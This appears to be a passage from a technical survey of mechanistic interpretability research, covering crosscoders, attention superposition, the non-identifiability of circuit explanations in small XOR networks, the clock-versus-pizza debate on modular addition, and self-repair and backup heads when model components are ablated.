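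Crosscoders also remove duplicate features. Lindsey and colleagues imagine a model that combines two features into a third, and all three then stay in the residual stream. Separate autoencoders for each layer would produce 13 features, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three. They warn that the crosscoder's simpler diagram probably shows a different causal chain from the one in the model.

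Preliminary experiments in 2024 used a model with 18 layers. With the same total number of latents, one crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, so the layers shared a good deal of structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computing to reach the same loss. The length of a latent's writing direction usually peaked in one layer and decreased on either side, often so gradually that the latent had a substantial presence in most of the model. The direction also changed between layers, even where the latent was strong, so the layers weren't just passing the features along unchanged.

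### How many layers a latent depends on

These lengths show where a crosscoder latent writes. They don't show which layers switch it on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the second property by setting the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and recording the relative change in each latent's activation. If $S_i^\ell$ is the average change in latent $i$ when layer $\ell$ is missing, the latent's functional coherence is

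$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

With eight layers, this measure ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all layers matter equally. Applying the same formula to the lengths of the writing directions gives a measure called norm coherence.

For ordinary crosscoders, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. A functional coherence of 2 can come from two layers with equal changes, or from one layer with a change of 0.7 and seven with 0.1 each (1.4/0.7 = 2). Either way, one or two layers dominate a latent that appears to be present in all eight. The two studies also differ in how evenly the writing directions spread, which may be partly because they trained their crosscoders differently. Lindsey and colleagues' loss penalizes a latent's length in every layer, whereas Demou and colleagues limited only the number of active latents.

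The proposed remedy builds every latent's weights in all layers from a common, smaller set of factors, so that training can't adjust each layer separately. It also hides each layer from the crosscoder at random, 5% of the time, but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct all of them. A latent that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. Sharing factors alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding the masking roughly doubled it. Some of the resulting latents with scores near 7 responded to US states and cities, or to verbs such as "lobbying" and "pleaded". Latents with scores near 1 responded to digits or closing brackets. In Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, 3,319 latents had a shared meaning as judged by a language model, compared with 405 from an ordinary crosscoder.

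The tests of usefulness don't support the idea that the wider spread made the latents better. When Demou and colleagues used latents to classify texts, the version without masking scored best in all four models they tried (74 to 82, against 68 to 74 with masking). Most of the benefit on this test therefore came from the shared factors. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

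Functional coherence is also limited as evidence about the language model, because zeroing a layer changes the crosscoder's input but not the language model's computation. A feature that sits unchanged in eight layers of the residual stream can be read from any one of them, and a crosscoder that reads only one gets a functional coherence of 1. Training with masking then makes it read the other copies too. The score therefore doesn't show whether one layer or several computed the feature. The result does undermine the use of evenly spread writing directions as evidence for cross-layer features.

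In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one ordinary sparse autoencoder on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Each latent therefore stands for the same direction in every layer. They expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because what each layer writes to the residual stream remains there. Over ten million tokens, individual latents were active in many layers. But on any single token, a latent was often active in only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in the layers where a latent was active was about a hundred times larger across tokens than within a single token.

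This could happen because a feature's direction changes slightly from layer to layer, so that different latents represent it at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this explanation by translating every layer's vectors into the last layer's coordinates, using maps that other researchers had trained to predict the model's output. The translation made little difference. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the maps may not correct for changes in the directions of individual features. In larger models, more latents stayed active over several layers.

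### Built jointly, carried along or amplified

A feature can appear in many layers for at least three reasons. Several layers may each have computed part of it, as in the scattered network. One layer may have written it, and it stayed in the running sum because nothing removed it. Or one layer may have written it weakly and later layers strengthened it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their gradually growing features are consistent with both the first and third explanations.

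An experimenter can distinguish the three by tracking the feature's strength from layer to layer and then erasing it from the residual stream partway through the network.

| How the feature arises | Strength from layer to layer | After erasing it partway |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers build it | Grows in steps | Later layers still add their usual share |
| One layer writes it and the rest leave it alone | Jumps once, then stays level | It stays absent |
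| One layer writes it and later layers amplify it | Grows in steps | It stays absent, since there is nothing to amplify |

Two complications can spoil the test. If the feature's direction changes between layers, the experimenter has to know its direction in each one, or the feature will seem to have vanished. Some models also compensate for damage, so an erased feature may return because a later layer did something it wouldn't normally do. Comparing what that layer adds with what it adds in an undisturbed run helps, because a layer that was building part of the feature all along should add about the same amount in both.

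A Google DeepMind team ran a closely related test on how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The model has to combine the first name and surname, since Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball but a Michael Duncan may not. The team had already traced this step to five consecutive MLP blocks. Their simplest hypothesis, which was very close to the scattered network, was that neurons in all five blocks compute ANDs directly from the two names and no block uses another's results. To test it, they mean-ablated the connection between each pair of blocks and left the blocks' other connections unchanged.

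Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut connections from the first of the five blocks. This isn't conclusive, because a block might make the same change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later blocks might work properly only with that change. The second test avoids this problem. A neuron shows signs of computing an AND if it responds to "Michael Jordan" more than its responses to the two names separately would predict. The team measured how much of this excess arose inside the neuron and how much was already in its input. For neurons that directly affected the answer, the median share that arose inside was about 23%, so earlier blocks had evidently done much of the combining. The team was wary of such an elaborate measurement, but both tests suggest that the five blocks work partly in sequence.

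One neuron in this group appeared to both build and amplify. It responded more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random other athlete 89% of the time. Its input weights pointed partly in the same direction as its output (a cosine similarity of 0.46), as one would expect of an amplifier. But when the team removed its output direction and two others linked to baseball from its input, it still responded more strongly to the baseball player 83% of the time. The neuron was probably adding information of its own, unless earlier blocks had written "baseball" in some direction that the team left in.

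### Superposition across attention heads

Before an attention head moves any information, it scores the earlier positions in the text to decide how to divide its attention. Two heads can combine to do something that neither does alone. Suppose head A divides its attention equally between a name and a verb, while head B attends only to the verb. If A writes what it finds with weight 2 and B writes with weight −1, the verb cancels and the sum contains only the name:

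$$2\left(\tfrac12\,\text{name} + \tfrac12\,\text{verb}\right) - \text{verb} = \text{name}$$

A researcher who inspected A would see a head that attends to names and verbs, and B would appear unrelated to names.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "attention unit" for an operation like this one, which moves one kind of information between certain positions. It defines attention superposition as an arrangement in which a unit is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several units.

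An attention head can do several jobs without sharing any of them with other heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two pieces of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and looks from one line break back to an earlier one. The head's internal activations fell into separate clusters for the three jobs. This makes the head polysemantic, but it doesn't show that other heads do parts of the same jobs. It can also be hard to tell how many jobs a head has. Another head seemed at first to pick answers in multiple-choice questions, but it was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it always does the same job, finding whatever content the model has marked as relevant.

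*Summing Up the Facts* mentions a toy example of attention superposition that its creators later decided wasn't quite a case of it. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) has a clearer example. Its small transformers learned several regression tasks at once, and two heads were enough for each task. With four heads and two tasks, each task got its own pair. With only three heads, all three contributed to both tasks, and one had weights of both signs. Limited capacity should produce this kind of sharing, and in this setting the experimenters knew exactly what the heads had to compute.

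Two further studies found hints that features are spread across attention heads, without knowing the units in advance. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads in one layer each accounted for more than a tenth of its variance. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined a small transformer whose second-layer heads looked alike on average but attended differently on individual sequences. The heads' combined effect also differed from the sum of their individual effects. The paper calls this preliminary evidence.

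Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two possibilities in an 18-layer language model in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a sparse replacement for an attention layer in which each latent could use any weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns, including negative weights like that of head B. A second version, in which each latent had to use a single head, typically needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and its latents more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Some loss was inevitable because the second version was more restricted, so the poorer latents are stronger evidence of superposition than the need for more of them. Jermyn and colleagues called the comparison a "moderate update" towards superposition.

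They also trained a sparse autoencoder on heads from layers 4 and 10 together, chosen because both layers contained clear induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. It needed about half as many active latents as two separate autoencoders did for the same error, which they took as significant evidence that attention features cross layers. However, if heads in the two layers move the same information, one latent can represent both, whether each layer does part of the job or all of it. This result is therefore consistent with redundancy as well as superposition.

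He et al. estimated how common this spreading is in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 tiny heads, each of which writes in a single direction. Only 64 of these are active on any token. For each tiny head, they counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of its output. About half needed one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text describes about 25% of the tiny heads as spread over several original heads, which matches the share that need at least three. These counts come from a replacement that reproduces the original layer imperfectly. Some of the spreading may also be duplication. One tiny head, which predicts a repeated "you", drew almost equally on two original heads that both continue repeated patterns.

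Units can also work together without superposition. On the prompt "36+62=", He et al. found three tiny heads in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. The number is distributed over the three heads, which Olah calls composition, and each head has a clear meaning of its own.

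The number of heads that seem to carry a computation can depend on how researchers intervene on it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied a prompt about an Aunt Sally that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with her name. They calculated how much each head contributed to carrying "Sally" forward, then removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the attention-score calculation in the heads that contributed most. The model switched to generic aunts' names only when they intervened on roughly 3 to 10% of all its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that heads in later layers had been compensating for the disturbed ones. If so, more than half of the heads in the larger set were needed only because of this compensation, and the computation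 on the undisturbed prompt was less widely spread than the first count suggested.

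## Small networks in which every explanation can be checked

A researcher who finds a circuit in a language model can test it, but can't list all the other circuits that would pass the same test, because there are too many to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to try the candidate explanations one by one, and counted how many passed.

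The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. It has to work in steps. For instance, one neuron might compute OR, another AND, and a later one combine them into "OR but not AND". An explanation has to state each step and where in the network it happens.

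### Starting from the place or from the algorithm

In a where-then-what search, researchers look for a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting all other neurons and connections, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, counting activations above a cut-off as 1 and the rest as 0. A reading is consistent if the neuron's value always matches the gate's output for the values of the neuron's inputs.

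A what-then-where search starts from an algorithm, such as "OR but not AND", and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The test is an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on an input $b$ but gives the chosen neurons the values they have on another input $s$, then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of all pairs of inputs on which the outputs agree:

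$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s\in X}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) = A_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $V$ the chosen neurons, $Z$ the algorithm's variable and $X$ the set of inputs.

The XOR network had 85 circuits that made no errors. These had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

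### What the rival explanations disagree about

The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit from a second XOR network, and some of them barely differ. For example, one neuron receives the values NAND ("not both") and NOR ("neither"). It could be computing "NAND or NOR", or it could be copying NAND and ignoring NOR. The two readings differ only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which would require both inputs to be off and on at once. Unlike with the neuron that detects either French or the word "le", no further input could show which reading is right. An experimenter would have to set NOR to 1 and NAND to 0 directly.

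Other readings differ more. One first-layer neuron's activation is highest when neither input is on, lower when only one is on, and lowest when both are. With a cut-off of −0.003 the neuron is a NAND gate, and with a cut-off of 0.321 it is a NOR gate. In half of the 24 readings this neuron computes NAND and its neighbour computes NOR, and in the other half the roles are reversed.

Interchange interventions rule out more explanations. The second network had 114,230 consistent readings across all its circuits, but only four of 56 formulas for XOR reached an IIA of 1, in twelve placements. (The formulas used only AND, OR and NOT, so the two searches didn't cover exactly the same candidates.) These four are similar. "OR and not AND" and "not (AND or NOR)" use the same neurons and differ only in which value counts as 1, and the other two formulas add an unnecessary step. The remaining explanations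 differ mostly in where they place the gates, since either of two neurons can serve as the OR gate. The largest totals therefore exaggerate how many different algorithms fit, but more than one explanation passes even the stricter test.

### A definition of non-identifiability

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations. For a given behaviour and a given kind of explanation, they call two explanations incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A method is non-identifiable if incompatible explanations pass its tests equally well.

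*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same research group, turns this into a formula. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were set to 0. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up. The problem is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error. Whether it is depends on the questions and the allowed explanations as well as on the network. If some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that do.

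The paper's example works like the network with two French neurons, where a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one. If the experimenter switches on the first neuron while the network reads an English text, the output becomes "French", which a circuit containing only the second neuron can't predict. Only a circuit with both neurons predicts the output when either one is switched on. Choosing interventions like these removes the ambiguity caused by the redundant neurons.

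Finding the smallest circuit can also be difficult, because removing neurons one at a time can miss it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden neurons that all equal the input $x$ when $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is again $x$. Removing any one neuron makes the output wrong, so a one-at-a-time search keeps all three, even though the first or the third alone would give the right output.

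### Two algorithms in one network

The theory behind interchange interventions is called causal abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) restates its usual definition, which divides the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the leftovers. A map $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

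$$\tau(N_I) = A_{\omega(I)}$$

for every intervention $I$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. IIA tests only part of this. It compares final outputs after swapping one variable at a time, and only to values that the variable takes on real inputs.

In a small example, two incompatible algorithms can both pass. A network has to output 1 when an odd number of its three inputs, A, B and C, are on, and 0 otherwise. Algorithm P checks whether A and B differ and reverses the answer if C is on. Algorithm Q checks whether B and C differ and reverses the answer if A is on. The network's unit $p$ is 1 when A and B differ, and its unit $q$ is 1 when B and C differ. Its output is 1 when an odd number of $p$, $q$ and B are 1.

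When only A is on, $p$ is 1, $q$ is 0 and the output is 1. Replacing $p$ with a 0 from another run changes the output to 0. Algorithm P predicts this, because A and B now count as equal and C is off. Replacing $q$ with a 1 instead also changes the output to 0, as algorithm Q predicts. The predictions hold for every pair of runs, because $q$ and B together determine C, and $p$ and B together determine A. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 1, although they disagree about which two inputs the network compares first.

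Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation must also justify omitting any parts it leaves out. Neither algorithm would pass. Algorithm P, for example, leaves out $q$, even though changing $q$ changes the output. The full explanation is that the network makes both comparisons and uses B to correct for counting it twice.

In a model with superposition, the algorithm's variables won't match groups of neurons, so researchers first transform the activations, usually with a rotation, and swap values in the new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that the hidden activations still distinguish all the inputs. In an experiment on completing a sentence with the right name,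 they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the transformation was evidently supplying the computation.

Allowing only linear transformations avoids this result but assumes that the model represents the relevant features linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler transformations were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the transformation gives some information about the model.

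### Larger networks, more tasks and noisier inputs

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count while varying the number of neurons per hidden layer. As that number increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the where-then-what search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the what-then-where search. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

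When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. A network trained on more gates presumably has fewer spare neurons that could perform the same function.

Varying the inputs more did not eliminate the competing explanations. For XOR, the tests already use all four possible inputs, but noise can still vary their exact values. Training with noise cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of readings went up. The what-then-where counts didn't change significantly. Networks trained on unevenly distributed inputs had more circuits, so some of the ambiguity depends on the training data. But even some untrained networks that happened to compute a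 logic gate had several explanations.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether two explanations are really different concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some of the networks represented the numbers as points around circles, and the researchers described two ways of adding them.

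The clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour dial, 2 is at 60 degrees and 4 is at 120, and their sum, 180 degrees, is the position of 6. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5, though closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the dial, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 0 and 6 or 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

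The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite positions. In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues had held constant, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention looked more like a clock, and its scores for correct answers depended much less on the distance between the inputs.

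The pizza network compensated for its blind spots by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle weren't opposite on the others. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. No circle could do the whole task alone, so the circles aren't redundant pathways. A researcher who found only one would have found a real part of the computation, but one that gives the wrong answer to most sums. Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of deeper ones, met the paper's strict criterion for circles.

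Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In hundreds of trained networks, they examined all the neurons belonging to one circle as a group. Before the non-linear step, the combined activations formed the filled disc that midpoints produce, even in the original clock network. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". The two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the algorithms also did not reliably separate the two designs.

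There is strong evidence that the networks share a geometry, but they are not identical. One of those measures compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. By that measure, the statistical distance between the designs was 0.78, more than half the largest distance between any two designs in the study (1.35). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that in the networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons already respond partly to the sum of the inputs, which is closer to the clock.

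*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both designs at a higher level. One group of neurons favours candidate answers about four apart, other groups use other spacings, and the network outputs the candidate that all the groups favour. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. At this level the clock and the pizza are variants of one algorithm, and this description is compatible with one based on the network's midpoints.

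That answer works less well for the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level of description fixed. An explanation in which one neuron computes NAND and its neighbour NOR isn't a more abstract version of one with the roles reversed. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network, so several could be acceptable. Even then, the choice can matter, because explanations that agree on every test so far can give different predictions for new inputs or for a modified network.

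### From small networks to large ones

The XOR networks show that an explanation can pass these tests perfectly without being the only one that does. They don't show how many explanations would pass for a typical circuit in a language model. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on more tasks had fewer. A language model is both very large and trained on a huge range of tasks, so the two trends point in opposite directions.

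Méloux and colleagues also used slightly more realistic data, studying a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers were too wide to search, but its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the early layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Pretrained language models also have alternative circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable ones in models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

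## What happens when a component is removed

Researchers can't compare a language model's circuit with every alternative, so they usually test it by removing parts and measuring how much worse the model performs. The result is easy to interpret only if the remaining parts behave as they did before, but their behavior often changes.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

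The circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Others carry this information to the final "to", where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guess that these two limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

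Most of these jobs involved several heads. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found, all at once, by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the name. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured "John".

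Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again by their effect on the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it 1.9 times as much as the sum of the separate effects. If the heads contributed independently, that ratio would be about 1, so each group was compensating for part of the other's loss.

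Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was keeping the margin up, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the undamaged model. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour can therefore still be incomplete, like one that contains only one of the two French neurons. Wang and colleagues propose that a complete circuit $C$ should respond to damage as the full model $M$ does. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the difference

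$$\left|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average margin and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads. Their own circuit, backups included, passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most revealing sets, they found some for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. Even this carefully mapped circuit left something out.

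### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced.

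McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also harm later layers that depend on it. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. When they removed the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer has been removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

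McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between these responses with two toy models. In both, an early component writes $x$ and a later one adds something to it. In the first, the later component always writes the negative of what the early one wrote, so the sum is zero whether or not the early component is present. In the second, the later component writes nothing while the early one works, and writes $x$ when the early one fails. Removing the early component leaves the output unchanged in both models, but only the second contains a backup.

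The cause was unclear. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to their loss. But McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.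 It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

One of the mechanisms they found is rescaling, which involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions come out larger. For example, if a token's logit is 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. If rescaling then multiplies this by 1.02, the logit is 9.69, and the measured loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

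Another mechanism, called anti-erasure, resembles the first toy model. A neuron that normally cancels 70% of a head's contribution stops doing so when the head is removed, so the logit falls by only 30% of that contribution. A few neurons often produced much of this effect, but they were different neurons on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also hypothesize more broadly that each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. If an early head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. In support, they note that the backup name movers also copy names in more general text. These backup heads also copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, the model didn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token.

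### What each direction of patching misses

Self-repair also affects activation patching. To test whether a component is necessary, researchers put a value from an altered prompt into the normal run, which they call noising. The test for sufficiency is called denoising.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways two parts can feed a later one. In an AND arrangement the later part needs both, in an OR arrangement either is enough, and in an additive arrangement their contributions add up. Noising one part at a time detects the parts of an AND, and denoising one part at a time detects the parts of an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR arrangements, but this description fits only if both heads are active in the normal run. If the backup is inactive while the main head works, the value saved from that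 run is that of an inactive head, so restoring it does nothing.

| Arrangement | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed (AND) | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| Either part enough, both active (OR) | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| Contributions add up | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour partly returns |
| Main part with an inactive backup | No effect | Behaviour returns only for the main part |

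Most automated circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss members of OR arrangements. A search that removes connections one by one will delete the first member, find that the second is now necessary, and keep it. Which member it keeps depends on the order of removal, which is one reason repeated searches can return different circuits. Faster methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients may miss both members.

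Chen and colleagues propose running the search with both noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND arrangements, those found only by denoising belong to OR arrangements, and those found by both are additive. The two searches have to be equally strict, or additive connections are misclassified. Comparing them also can't reveal a backup that is completely inactive in the normal run.

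### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, looks for heads that become important only after others have gone. The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method then does the following:

1. It removes $u$ from the intact model and records the change in all the logits, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$.
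2. It removes $S$ and records the new logits, $z_S$.
3. It removes $u$ as well and records the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup u}$.
4. It converts both changes into sizes and subtracts:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gave each token and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't affect $\mathcal{E}$, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score doesn't use the correct answer, so a researcher can apply it without knowing what the heads are supposed to do. Subtracting the first size prevents a head from scoring well only because it always matters.

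Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always replace this comparison. For example, suppose a primary unit writes 1 to the output, a backup writes 0 while the primary works and 1 when it fails, and an irrelevant unit always writes 0. If the backup and the irrelevant unit are connected to the output with the same weight, they look identical in the intact model. Both have an activation of 0, a small change to either would affect the output equally, and removing either does nothing. After the primary is removed, removing the backup lowers the output by 1, while removing the irrelevant unit still does nothing.

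A second proof shows that, with one primary unit, $\delta_{u|S}-\delta_u$ equals the damage from removing both units minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone. With several, the difference is the sum of all interactions between the candidate and every combination of primary units, so the researcher doesn't have to test each combination separately.

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation could identify the eight known backups among 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar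 damage at similar depths, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by their influence after removing the same name movers. A measure closer to the original selection, which requires knowing the right answer, scored 0.971. The freezing test is more independent. Freezing the method's own top eight heads after the removal eliminated 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the figure for random heads varied a lot.

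The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with directly measured repair in 12 further cases. The scores and measurements agreed in direction in 11 cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected improved an incomplete circuit for continuing repeated patterns more than random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

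### Repair as a fixed opposing influence

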